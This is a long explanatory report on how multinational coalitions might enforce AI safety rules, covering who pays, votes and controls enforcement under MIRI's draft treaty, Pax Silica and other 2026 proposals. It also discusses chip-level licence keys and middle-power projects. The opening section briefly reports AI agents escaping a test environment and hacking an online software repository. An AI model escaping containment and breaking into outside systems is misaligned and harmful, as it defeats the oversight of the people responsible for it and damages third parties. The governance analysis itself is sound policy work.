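# Burden-sharing and real control in multinational coalitions enforcing AI safety rules

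## What an AI enforcement coalition would do, and what it means to control one

An AI enforcement coalition is a group of states that jointly detects, deters or stops breaches of agreed AI rules by members or outsiders. No such coalition existed in December 2026. Several proposals would create one, mostly to hold back the most capable systems, known as frontier models, until their developers can show that people will keep control of them. A typical rule would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

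One reason for governments to pursue such limits together is that harm from a badly controlled system crosses borders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that cross-border risks need international safeguards.

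Restraint by one country may also help its rivals. Fortune (2026) described a long-held belief that a pause in AI development would give China an advantage. It also reported that some experts propose to address this with a deal like those in nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can verify the other's. The means of enforcement are spread across several countries. American firms design most of the advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them on Dutch machines, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. A government that tried to police this supply chain alone would need cooperation from factories in other countries.

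Preventing a catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Each government can hope to benefit while others pay, which economists call free riding. So even states that agree on the rules still have to settle who pays and who decides what the coalition does.

### The tasks, and who could carry them out

Enforcement involves a handful of tasks, and few states could do all of them. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is one attempt to write these tasks into a treaty.

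The coalition would first have to find the chips and the data centres. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of electricity, so a large project is hard to hide. Members would need to contribute intelligence, including satellite images, intercepted messages, customs files, chip makers' sales records and electricity data. The United States and a few other powers have the satellites and the spies, but the governments of trading hubs hold the customs files, which contain shipping details that satellites cannot capture.

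Inspection needs people who can examine a training run and test a finished model, and such people are scarce. Britain has a government body for this, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and Japan has a counterpart. A member that supplies this expertise is making an in-kind contribution, meaning one other than money. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers of the two countries committed to explore closer work between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, including sharing best practice in testing and evaluation. That is about as close to joint inspection as governments have come, but it gives nobody the right to enter a data centre, which the host state has to grant.

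Export control means refusing to sell. Only states at a chokepoint, a stage of the chip supply chain held by so few firms or states that they can cut others off, can contribute much. The candidates are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and their firms would bear the lost sales. Supply-chain cooperation is far from enforcement, as South Korea's conduct so far illustrates. At the founding of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, South Korea's vice foreign minister offered the strengths of Korean companies in batteries, semiconductors and energy, according to The Korea Herald's *US, S. Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration*. Seoul made that offer to keep goods flowing, but an enforcement coalition would need the same companies to withhold them.

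Sanctions require a broader coalition. They need large markets and the banks through which others must pay, which points to the United States and the European Union. They also need the target's ordinary trading partners, because any one of them can become a route around the embargo. A mid-sized economy can therefore affect sanctions more by leaving the coalition than by joining it.

The last task is to disrupt a prohibited project that nothing else has stopped, by cyberattack, sabotage or, at the extreme, military force. Very few states could do this at a distance. Others could offer bases, overflight rights or air defence. They would then share the risk of retaliation, and might bear more of it than the attacker if they are closer to the target. Erez Askal, who heads the National AI Directorate in the Israeli prime minister's office, told Israel National News (*Israel signs landmark US-led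 agreement to protect critical AI technologies*) that Israel brings operational experience in defence and cyber to its partners in Pax Silica. He was talking about protecting computing and energy infrastructure, but the experience is relevant here because attacking such infrastructure draws on much the same knowledge.

Members can also contribute by giving up AI development of their own, though this appears in no budget. Only states with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, can contribute much this way. Iceland would lose almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models, but for the United States the same promise would affect company revenues, military plans and the lead over China. President Trump told CBS that guardrails were acceptable so long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express'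 *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, a view that implies a slowdown would reduce security as well as revenue.

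This burden is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what an untrained model would have earned or what damage it would have done. A government can exaggerate its sacrifice, or promise not to build something it could never have built. States behind the frontier worry that a freeze would preserve the current ranking.

### Belonging, paying, voting and controlling

Discussions of coalitions often conflate membership, contribution, voting power and control over the outcome, though a state can have some of these without the others. Suppose thirty states form a coalition that decides by simple majority, with one vote each, and they consider cutting off chip-making machines to a country that is running a prohibited project. One member has done nothing since signing the founding declaration, while another pays a fifth of the inspectors' budget, yet their votes count equally. The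 motion passes by twenty-nine to one. The single vote against comes from the only state whose industry makes the machines, and its government declines to withdraw the export licences, so the machines keep arriving.

Every member in this example had formal authority, the right to decide that a treaty, charter or command order gives. One state had real control over the embargo, which is the ability in practice to start, stop or redirect what the coalition does. That state had no veto, the power to block a decision alone. It lost the vote and the decision stood, but it did not carry the decision out. It could also have begun the embargo a year earlier without asking anyone.

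Different governments may hold the power to start, stop and redirect enforcement. A member that owns the satellites can steer inspectors towards some sites and away from others by choosing what data to share, without a vote. Control can also vary by task. The state that decides whether an embargo happens may have no influence over a military operation.

The member that signed and did nothing is an example of nominal participation, in which a country is declared and counted as a member but contributes little or has little say. Its membership may still be useful if governments and publics take thirty member countries as a sign that the coalition has a right to act. Whether they do, and whether they should, are separate questions from who controls the coalition. An outsider can learn more about control from what happened when members disagreed than from the member list or the budget, which cannot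 show who has it.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had announced or proposed five arrangements that touch on this subject. The US government now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and China agreed in September to use the term too, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the American documents the term means AI in general, though researchers usually keep it for a future system far beyond human ability.

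| Arrangement | Members | Commitments | Power to enforce limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (December 2025) and its San Francisco Declaration (15 November 2026) | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan in the group; ten states signed the Declaration on the day | Protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure; set up working groups | None as a group; each state applies its own laws |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | United States, China | Exchange views on risks and benefits; communicate about incidents | None |
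| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September 2026) | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Asks for mandatory testing, common standards and a possible international institution | None |
| France-led statement (9 November 2026) | Governments including Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain; AI companies | Common risk management, clear responsibility, early warning of incidents | None; voluntary |
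| Manchester Compact (proposed 30 November 2026) | None yet; intended for the G20 | Human control, openness about risks, independent assessment, public benefit | None; still to be negotiated |

Pax Silica has the most industrial weight of the five. Its members include several of the chokepoint states, and its official purpose is to secure the supply chains AI depends on. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to follow a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to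 secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no sanctions, no voting rule and no limit on what anyone may build. The word "enforcement" occurs once, where the signatories reaffirm cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies" to protect technology and infrastructure. "Respective" means that each government keeps its own policy and decides when to apply it.

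On 16 November, the day after the signing, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* describes a rule that would make data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil obtain an American licence for such chips. Singapore had just signed the Declaration, and its government may have known of the rule beforehand or even welcomed it. But signing gave Singapore no vote on this new burden on its data centre industry, because the Declaration creates no votes and Washington's authority over American chips comes from American law.

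The Call for Control has a broader membership and less leverage. The official text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the Commission, with both the president and the prime minister listed for Finland. They ask UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call itself sets no thresholds and founds no agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)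 notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list at its launch. The United States and China have more AI development to give up than any other countries.

France and Britain have since sponsored their own texts. Under the French text, developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models, but the Élysée announced no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology lawyer at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content was what the world needed, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". The British plan is newer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree to the Manchester Compact at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, and has offered AISI's help in evaluating companies' models, according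 to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The US position has to be inferred from several statements and actions. On 24 September 2026, before meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that both countries opposed guardrails and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Within two days the White House had announced the US-China dialogue and incident channel, without defining an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, promptly said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and officials still relied mainly on direct contact, according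 to the US broadcaster VOA.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Business Standard quotes the word as "robust" rather than "globalist". Yet Trump also told NBC, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis, and that they "didn't get into definitions". Bessent described a further understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it.

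These remarks are easier to reconcile if the objection is to any authority above the American government. Under a bilateral understanding, each side is responsible for restraining itself, and Washington keeps full control of American projects. China has a different objection. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive" blocs in AI, in VOA's paraphrase. A coalition with real powers would therefore need one or both governments to change position, or would have to act without them.

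None of the five arrangements can compel a state to stop developing AI, and none has yet faced an open dispute over whether to act against a violator, which would show who controls it. Evidence on who would bear the burdens and who would decide therefore has to come from other sources: draft treaties, economic models of alliances, the mathematics of voting, and the record of military coalitions and of controls on earlier technologies. This evidence applies better to inspections, embargoes and air strikes, which all have long histories, than to forgoing AI development, which has no close precedent. The nearest is probably the promise of most states not to build nuclear weapons, but that promise did not require them to give up a commercial industry.

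## A draft treaty read closely: who pays, who votes and who may act

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the fullest published text for such a coalition. Four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team released the draft in November. They propose that governments stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They offer the fifteen articles as an illustration for negotiators and concede that the political will to adopt them does not yet exist.

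### The case for a council of two

The argument starts from the lead the United States and China hold in AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A ban therefore has to bind every country, but it is worth having once the United States and China agree. They expect nearly all other countries to follow, because the two could jointly offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on holdouts.

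They also want few decision-makers. AI changes quickly, and every additional government with a say over the rules makes them slower to revise.

The claim that only two countries are indispensable is more convincing for AI developers than for chips. By the paper's own account, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The draft treaty does leave room on the council for states with "specific leverage over AI development".

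Two governments can act faster than fifteen when they agree, but if they need consensus, a disagreement stops them from acting, and there is no third member to break the tie. They are most likely to disagree when one accuses the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by having each power keep its own intelligence effort and its own right to act, so that neither depends on the council for protection against the other.

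In a companion essay, a member of the same team at MIRI compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition formed by rivals against an urgent external threat. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. The Chinese Communists and the Kuomintang allied against Japan after fighting each other. The author uses these cases to explain why the United States and China might cooperate and accept a large bill. The Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP at the peak, though the author expects a halt to AI to cost far less.

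The essay also contrasts the plan with nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep an existing weapon from spreading. MIRI's coalition would stop everyone, including its own leaders, from developing the technology. The author argues that deterrence won't work on some governments and companies because the prize is too tempting, so the coalition has to make their projects impossible.

This analogy helps to explain why rivals might sign, but it is less helpful about what they would do next. The wartime Allies fought an enemy outside their borders, whereas the most capable prohibited projects would probably be in the United States and China, and the two leading allies would spend much of their effort inspecting each other. The author grants that the threat is not external in the way a hostile state is. Duration is another difficulty. The essay calls the Chinese alliance brief and uneasy and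 notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, but MIRI's halt might have to hold for decades while the danger remained hypothetical to many of the people paying for it.

### The council, its budget and its power to amend

Article III creates two organs, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The council starts with the United States and China as its only members. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites and appoints the CTB's Director-General. The CTB tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the technical limits. All "proactive" council decisions require consensus, and either member can veto a CTB decision. In an emergency the Director-General can change certain limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

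Only the council's members pay for the regular budget, and they set the scale that divides it between them. Other parties owe nothing, which spares poorer states the expense but also means that they cannot gain influence by paying or by threatening to stop. The two council members do have that influence, and since the budget must be adopted by consensus, either could presumably cut off the CTB's funding by refusing to agree.

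Under Article XIV, an amendment to the treaty takes effect when the council reaches consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. The draft's commentary describes revisions as needing substantial support from the parties, but the clause requires no support from anyone outside the council. A state outside the council therefore has what voting theory calls zero power over amendments, and it could join under one set of limits and later face stricter ones.

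*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out nearly the same prohibitions on superintelligence as the council-of-two draft but under a different system of government. Every party has one vote in a conference that decides policy and the budget. A council of fifteen approves inspections by majority, all parties contribute on a scale derived from the UN's, and any party can block an amendment by rejecting it. The council-of-two draft relieves other states of a share of the bill, but it gives them no vote and no veto over changes to the treaty.

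### What the other parties take on

Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The MIRI agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². It also covers any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Subject | Duties of every party | Who decides |
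|---|---|---|
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations (Article IV) | Report the code, data and size in advance; admit inspectors | One American and one Chinese inspector, either of whom can refuse |
| Chip clusters (Article V) | Move them to declared, monitored sites within 120 days; update the register every 90 days; give 14 days' notice of transfers | The CTB, subject to a veto by either council member |
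| Chip-making equipment (Article VI) | Make no transfer without permission, even to another party | The council, by consensus |
| Research (Articles VIII and IX) | Ban or monitor listed research; penalise breaches; help with interviews and audits | The CTB, subject to a veto by either council member |
| Withdrawal (Article XV) | Give 12 months' notice; remove AI hardware or disable it permanently | The council approves who takes control of removed hardware |

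The threshold for approval is low enough that sixteen H100s would reach it in about a week, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 estimates that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of roughly that size. A university in Toronto that wanted to train a model with that much compute would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the site, and Article IV provides no appeal against a refusal. An American company would also need the Chinese inspector's approval, and a Chinese company the American inspector's, so each council member could block training in the other's country. Canada would have no such power over either.

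The draft would limit a chokepoint state's control over its own exports. The Netherlands, for example, could no longer let ASML sell a chip-making machine to a South Korean factory unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. It could still block the sale, because Article VI restricts transfers but does not require them. South Korea and Taiwan would face another limit, since the council may cap the number of AI chips produced worldwide each year.

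Taiwan's position would be even odder. The authors suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without becoming a party, much as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Article I reserves AI chips and the capacity to make them to parties, and Article VI sets a presumption against selling chip-making equipment to non-parties. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would therefore need a special exemption to keep making them. Even with that exemption, it would take on some of the heaviest industrial duties in the agreement but could not request an inspection or propose an amendment.

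The research rules give ordinary parties their clearest role. Each sends a representative to the CTB division that decides which research to ban and which to monitor. The rules cover more efficient training methods and better AI chips, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. However, either council member can veto the division's decisions, and the United States and China interview the researchers and supply the auditors who work inside high-risk organisations. Each party must also create or empower a domestic agency to police its own researchers. Articles V, VIII and IX provide no compensation for these costs, though the authors note that the US Constitution would require Washington to pay owners whose chips it seized.

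The two council members would still forgo the most AI development, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives up the American lead and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs have probably grown since they wrote. Their draft focuses on training new models, and they warned that AI able to automate much of AI research would require more invasive controls on how people use existing models. AI systems now do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. A treaty drafted today would probably need inspectors to examine that work too, which would make enforcement more expensive and more intrusive.

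A state that withdraws from the treaty must hand its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to someone the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. It also remains exposed to sabotage or attack if it later pursues superintelligence. The authors say these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. South Korea, for example, could lose its advanced chip factories if it withdrew.

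The same terms apply to the United States and China, but the draft contains little that could force either to comply. Article VII allows for a remote switch that would let the council disable chips when it cannot verify how their owners use them. Because the council acts by consensus, each member could presumably block the switch's use on its own chips. The authors mention, but leave out of the draft, an alternative that would let Washington and Beijing each permanently shut down the other's clusters without a joint decision.

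### Inspecting a suspected site

Suppose Japan suspects that a warehouse in Brazil contains an undeclared cluster of chips. Under Article X it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The council considers the evidence and can seek more information, drop the matter or propose an inspection, which both council members must approve. Brazil then has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Brazil and Japan choose the inspectors from lists that the CTB prepares with the parties in advance, and both countries must accept them. Inspectors may pass on to the council only what is relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

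Brazil has no vote in this process. It can object to particular inspectors, but Article X gives it no right to refuse the visit.

If the warehouse were in Nevada, Japan could make the same request, but the United States could block it by withholding consent, since neither Article X nor Article XI requires a council member to stand aside from a case about itself. China could do the same for a site on its own territory or in a country it wished to protect. The draft does not present the inspection rule as a privilege, so calling it one is an inference, but it follows directly from the consensus requirement. Under the rival draft, which has fifteen council members, the United States would need seven allies to defeat the same request if everyone voted.

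### Finding a violation

Under Article XI, a party that suspects a breach first notifies the suspected party and sends its concern to the Director-General and the council. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the council to step in. The council may then share what it knows, ask the CTB to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and decide whether a violation occurred.

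A finding allows the council to require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. The council can also call for sanctions or recommend the use of force, but both depend on other governments choosing to act.

It is unclear which voting rule applies here. Article III requires consensus for "proactive" decisions, but the draft's list of definitions omits that word, and a lawyer could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive. However, Article III gives no other rule, and MIRI's summary describes the council as governing by unanimous consensus. If rulings on complaints do require consensus, China could block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The summary also says that the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". It might be neutral in a dispute between Brazil and Japan, but it could not be in one between Japan and China.

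### Using force

Under the draft, the council judges a use of force only after it has happened. Article XII allows any party to take a Protective Action, a term that covers cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The party needs credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the coalition, is pursuing superintelligence or is about to. Article II makes this easier to show by presuming that any unauthorised project that breaks the training limits is aiming for superintelligence. The council can change those limits, and with them the grounds for a Protective Action.

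Except in emergencies, the acting party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party may not use it to annex territory. The party publishes its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, at the outset or as soon as security permits. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council then reviews what happened and can apply the remedies in Article XI if it finds the action unjustified.

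No step in this sequence requires the council's permission, regardless of whether international law allows pre-emptive force. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for resolving disputes will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Every party, from Iceland to the United States, therefore has the same right to disable a foreign data centre, but very few could use it.

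The review does not treat them equally either. If the United States carried out a strike, a finding against it would need American consent. If Australia did, Washington and Beijing could condemn the strike together, or either could protect Australia by declining to agree. A council member might also be able to prolong its own operation. One way a Protective Action can end is for the coalition to certify that the dangerous activity has ceased. If the CTB issues that certificate, the attacking member could veto it. These problems are also inferences from the wording, and negotiators could remove most of them by barring members from voting on their own conduct.

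### Control through information

Under Article X, the CTB must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, including chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Article IV separately requires it to share information about declared training runs with both governments. The United States and China would therefore receive South Korea's register of its chip clusters, but South Korea would have no matching right to see theirs. The council may invite parties of its choice to its discussions and show them sensitive material.

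A challenge inspection requires credible evidence, and these two governments would have far more of it than anyone else. Another party could gather evidence with its own spies or satellites, as Article X encourages, or get a tip from a whistleblower, whom the agreement protects. A country without strong intelligence services would mostly depend on what the two council members chose to share.

The authors chose this arrangement because they expect each power to insist on checking the other through its own analysis, and expect both to be suspicious of a CTB that withheld data. The argument is persuasive for data exchanged between the United States and China, but less so for South Korean data, which an impartial agency could check without giving two larger competitors a detailed picture of the country's computing industry. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes roughly that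 approach to training runs. Its agency keeps their details to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every party.

### The authors' replies, and what changed in 2026

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers, but they think the alternative is worse. They argue that without a halt, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology, and that if those people managed to align a superintelligence, few mechanisms could prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They add that multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency could reduce abuse.

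The comparison is serious for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it mainly concerns what a government might do to its own citizens and what a private company might do to everyone. A state that has to follow rules set by two others has a different complaint. The safeguard it would most want is multilateral control, which the council largely lacks.

The authors leave it to negotiation to settle who else should join the council. They recognise that other powerful states will sign only if the agreement suits their interests. Adding a member would presumably need the consent of both existing members, because changes to the governance structure require an amendment. A seat might also give a new member less power than it appears to, because the agreement gives the rights to approve training runs and to receive all of the CTB's data to the United States and China by name. If Britain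 joined, it would gain a veto on the council but would not automatically gain either right.

The May 2026 summary leaves this allocation of rights unchanged. It describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers, which seems less open to new members than the 2025 text, which anticipated that others might join. The summary also describes a possible path to the treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and then test verification together. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of this plan. Other countries would join only after the two had negotiated the commitments, so they would have little say over the draft and no vote under the finished treaty.

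The treaty text does not settle how governments would use their rights in practice. A Chinese inspector might approve American training runs as a formality, or delay them to gain leverage in a trade dispute, and Article IV permits both. Beijing might regard an American strike on a Chinese data centre as the measured action it is expected to tolerate under Article XII, or as the start of a war. Scher and colleagues cite earlier treaties to show that states can adopt similar clauses, but do not treat this as proof that the clauses will work. They note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite the sanctions that followed.

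## Competing designs: allies, middle powers, weighted votes and a universal body

The council of two gives Washington and Beijing almost every decision. Other writers would spread those decisions more widely, give them to Washington alone, or do without a coalition. Several of their designs are plans to build advanced AI jointly, with limits on outsiders to protect the project. These plans matter for enforcement because the governments that own such a project would also decide when to cut off an outsider's chips.

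### A partnership led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most capable models together. The likely members are Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies such as the Netherlands or France. China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage.

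The project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions. Allied governments would borrow to pay part of it, so each would risk less money than the United States would alone. They would also contribute in kind, drawing on the chip industry in the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. The data centres would be in the United States, where its security agencies would guard them.

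Belfield considers three ways of voting: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes partly tied to funding, as at the International Monetary Fund. Each could produce gridlock or leave Washington in the minority, so Belfield expects the US government to decide and its partners to have no formal vote. Washington would notify or consult them, and they could still complain or leave (the economist Albert Hirschman's "voice" and "exit"). Belfield compares this arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies take part but the United States has first access to the aircraft's advanced capabilities.

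Enforcement would rely on control over chips. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it, which would keep rivals from training frontier models. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would deny chips to any state without certified rules for its own developers.

A footnote about the Manhattan Project in Belfield's paper also contains a warning for the allies. Britain and Canada gave research and some scientists to an American project. By Belfield's account, the United States excluded them from its decisions and, after the war, denied them access to the bomb.

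A contribution gives influence only while the contributor can still withhold it. A country cannot take back research results it has shared. The Netherlands would be in a stronger position than wartime Britain because chip factories need a continuing supply of new machines, parts and maintenance. Modern Britain would mainly contribute talent and intelligence, so it would be closer to its wartime position.

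The threat to leave is therefore weak for many partners. Belfield replies that the allies could pool their resources in their own project, and cites reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. But the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield calls a rival project "very much a second-best alternative". A better reply is that a joint project is hard to run in secret. Several governments would know when a large training run was due to start, so China would have less reason to fear a surprise. That protects the partners against a secret American decision, but does little if the United States acts openly.

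### NATO and China, with keys to each other's chips

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a very different membership, the NATO states and China, without arguing for it, to study how a cap on training compute might end. This group includes the two leading developers and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so much of the chip supply chain would lie outside the agreement. Finke expects the signatories to press outsiders to join.

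The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A government that wanted the cap to lapse could presumably end it by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke mentions a variant in which only some signatories would have to consent. Choosing those signatories would then be the most important decision in the treaty.

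The main burden, as under MIRI's draft, is the AI development that the United States and China would forgo. The fixed term limits that burden, but as Finke acknowledges, it also gives developers a date to prepare for. They could spend the final year getting ready to race.

A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose the period by imagining an outsider that had enough chips to match the leading signatories and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so signatories would have time to respond. In practice, the right to withdraw is worth most to states that could restart training quickly. The United States could do so within weeks of leaving, while Norway would have little to restart.

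Finke's paper assumes that no signatory can physically stop another, so the main reason to comply is reputation. It also mentions a more favourable version, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how such keys might work. Each AI chip would carry a second processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to verify how the chip is used and enforce limits on that use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this a guarantee processor. Suppose the chip needs a new operating licence every month, valid only with digital signatures from two blocs. If China declines to sign, American chips stop working at the end of the month without anyone entering an American building. The United States could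 do the same to Chinese chips.

Blocs would probably seldom use this power. Its value is in bargaining, because it would give the leader a reason to listen if a country that was falling behind asked it to slow down or share its technology.

Joint signatures could also protect the safety rules stored in the chips. If a bloc refused to sign a rule change, the chips would keep running under the old rules, whereas withholding a licence stops them. The bloc could therefore prevent others from loosening the limits, but also from tightening them after someone discovered a new danger.

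Each additional keyholder raises the risk that at least one will withhold its key. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each had a one in a hundred chance of withholding its key in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28 per cent. Aarne and Petrie would lower that risk by giving the keys to blocs of states. But someone would have to control each bloc's key, and for NATO that would probably be the United States. Belgium, for example, would then formally belong to a group that could halt Chinese AI, but it could not order a halt itself.

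Each side also has to trust the hardware. A hidden flaw in the licence mechanism could let the bloc that designed it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. One remedy is to fit two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the overhead from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the result as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

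Some problems would remain even with sound hardware. A state able to make its own chips could gradually leave by producing ones without the mechanism, so the keys would bind importers most tightly, although the other states would have time to react. A state that found a flaw could free its own chips and then refuse to sign the fix, so that it alone was not bound by the rules. Governments would also have to register or replace the chips already in data centres.

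A general shutdown would also stop more than dangerous research. It would interrupt ordinary services now that more than a billion people use AI, so a government might hesitate to use it. Aarne and Petrie propose a narrower veto on training runs that advance the frontier, but say it would be difficult to implement.

### Middle powers acting first

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls bridge powers, build frontier models together. They can start without the agreement of the United States or China. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A country outside the top two must therefore choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind by avoiding them.

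Members would pool computing, data, researchers and money. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, which is too much for most governments acting alone but perhaps not for a group. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. It describes the governance as collective and cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents.

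Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises against this course because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It recommends that middle powers instead build things that powerful AI needs, such as factories, robots and semiconductors. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a late starter does not have to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Mistral, a French one, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Both arguments can be right, since a model that is somewhat behind might be good enough for a government that mainly wants to avoid dependence.

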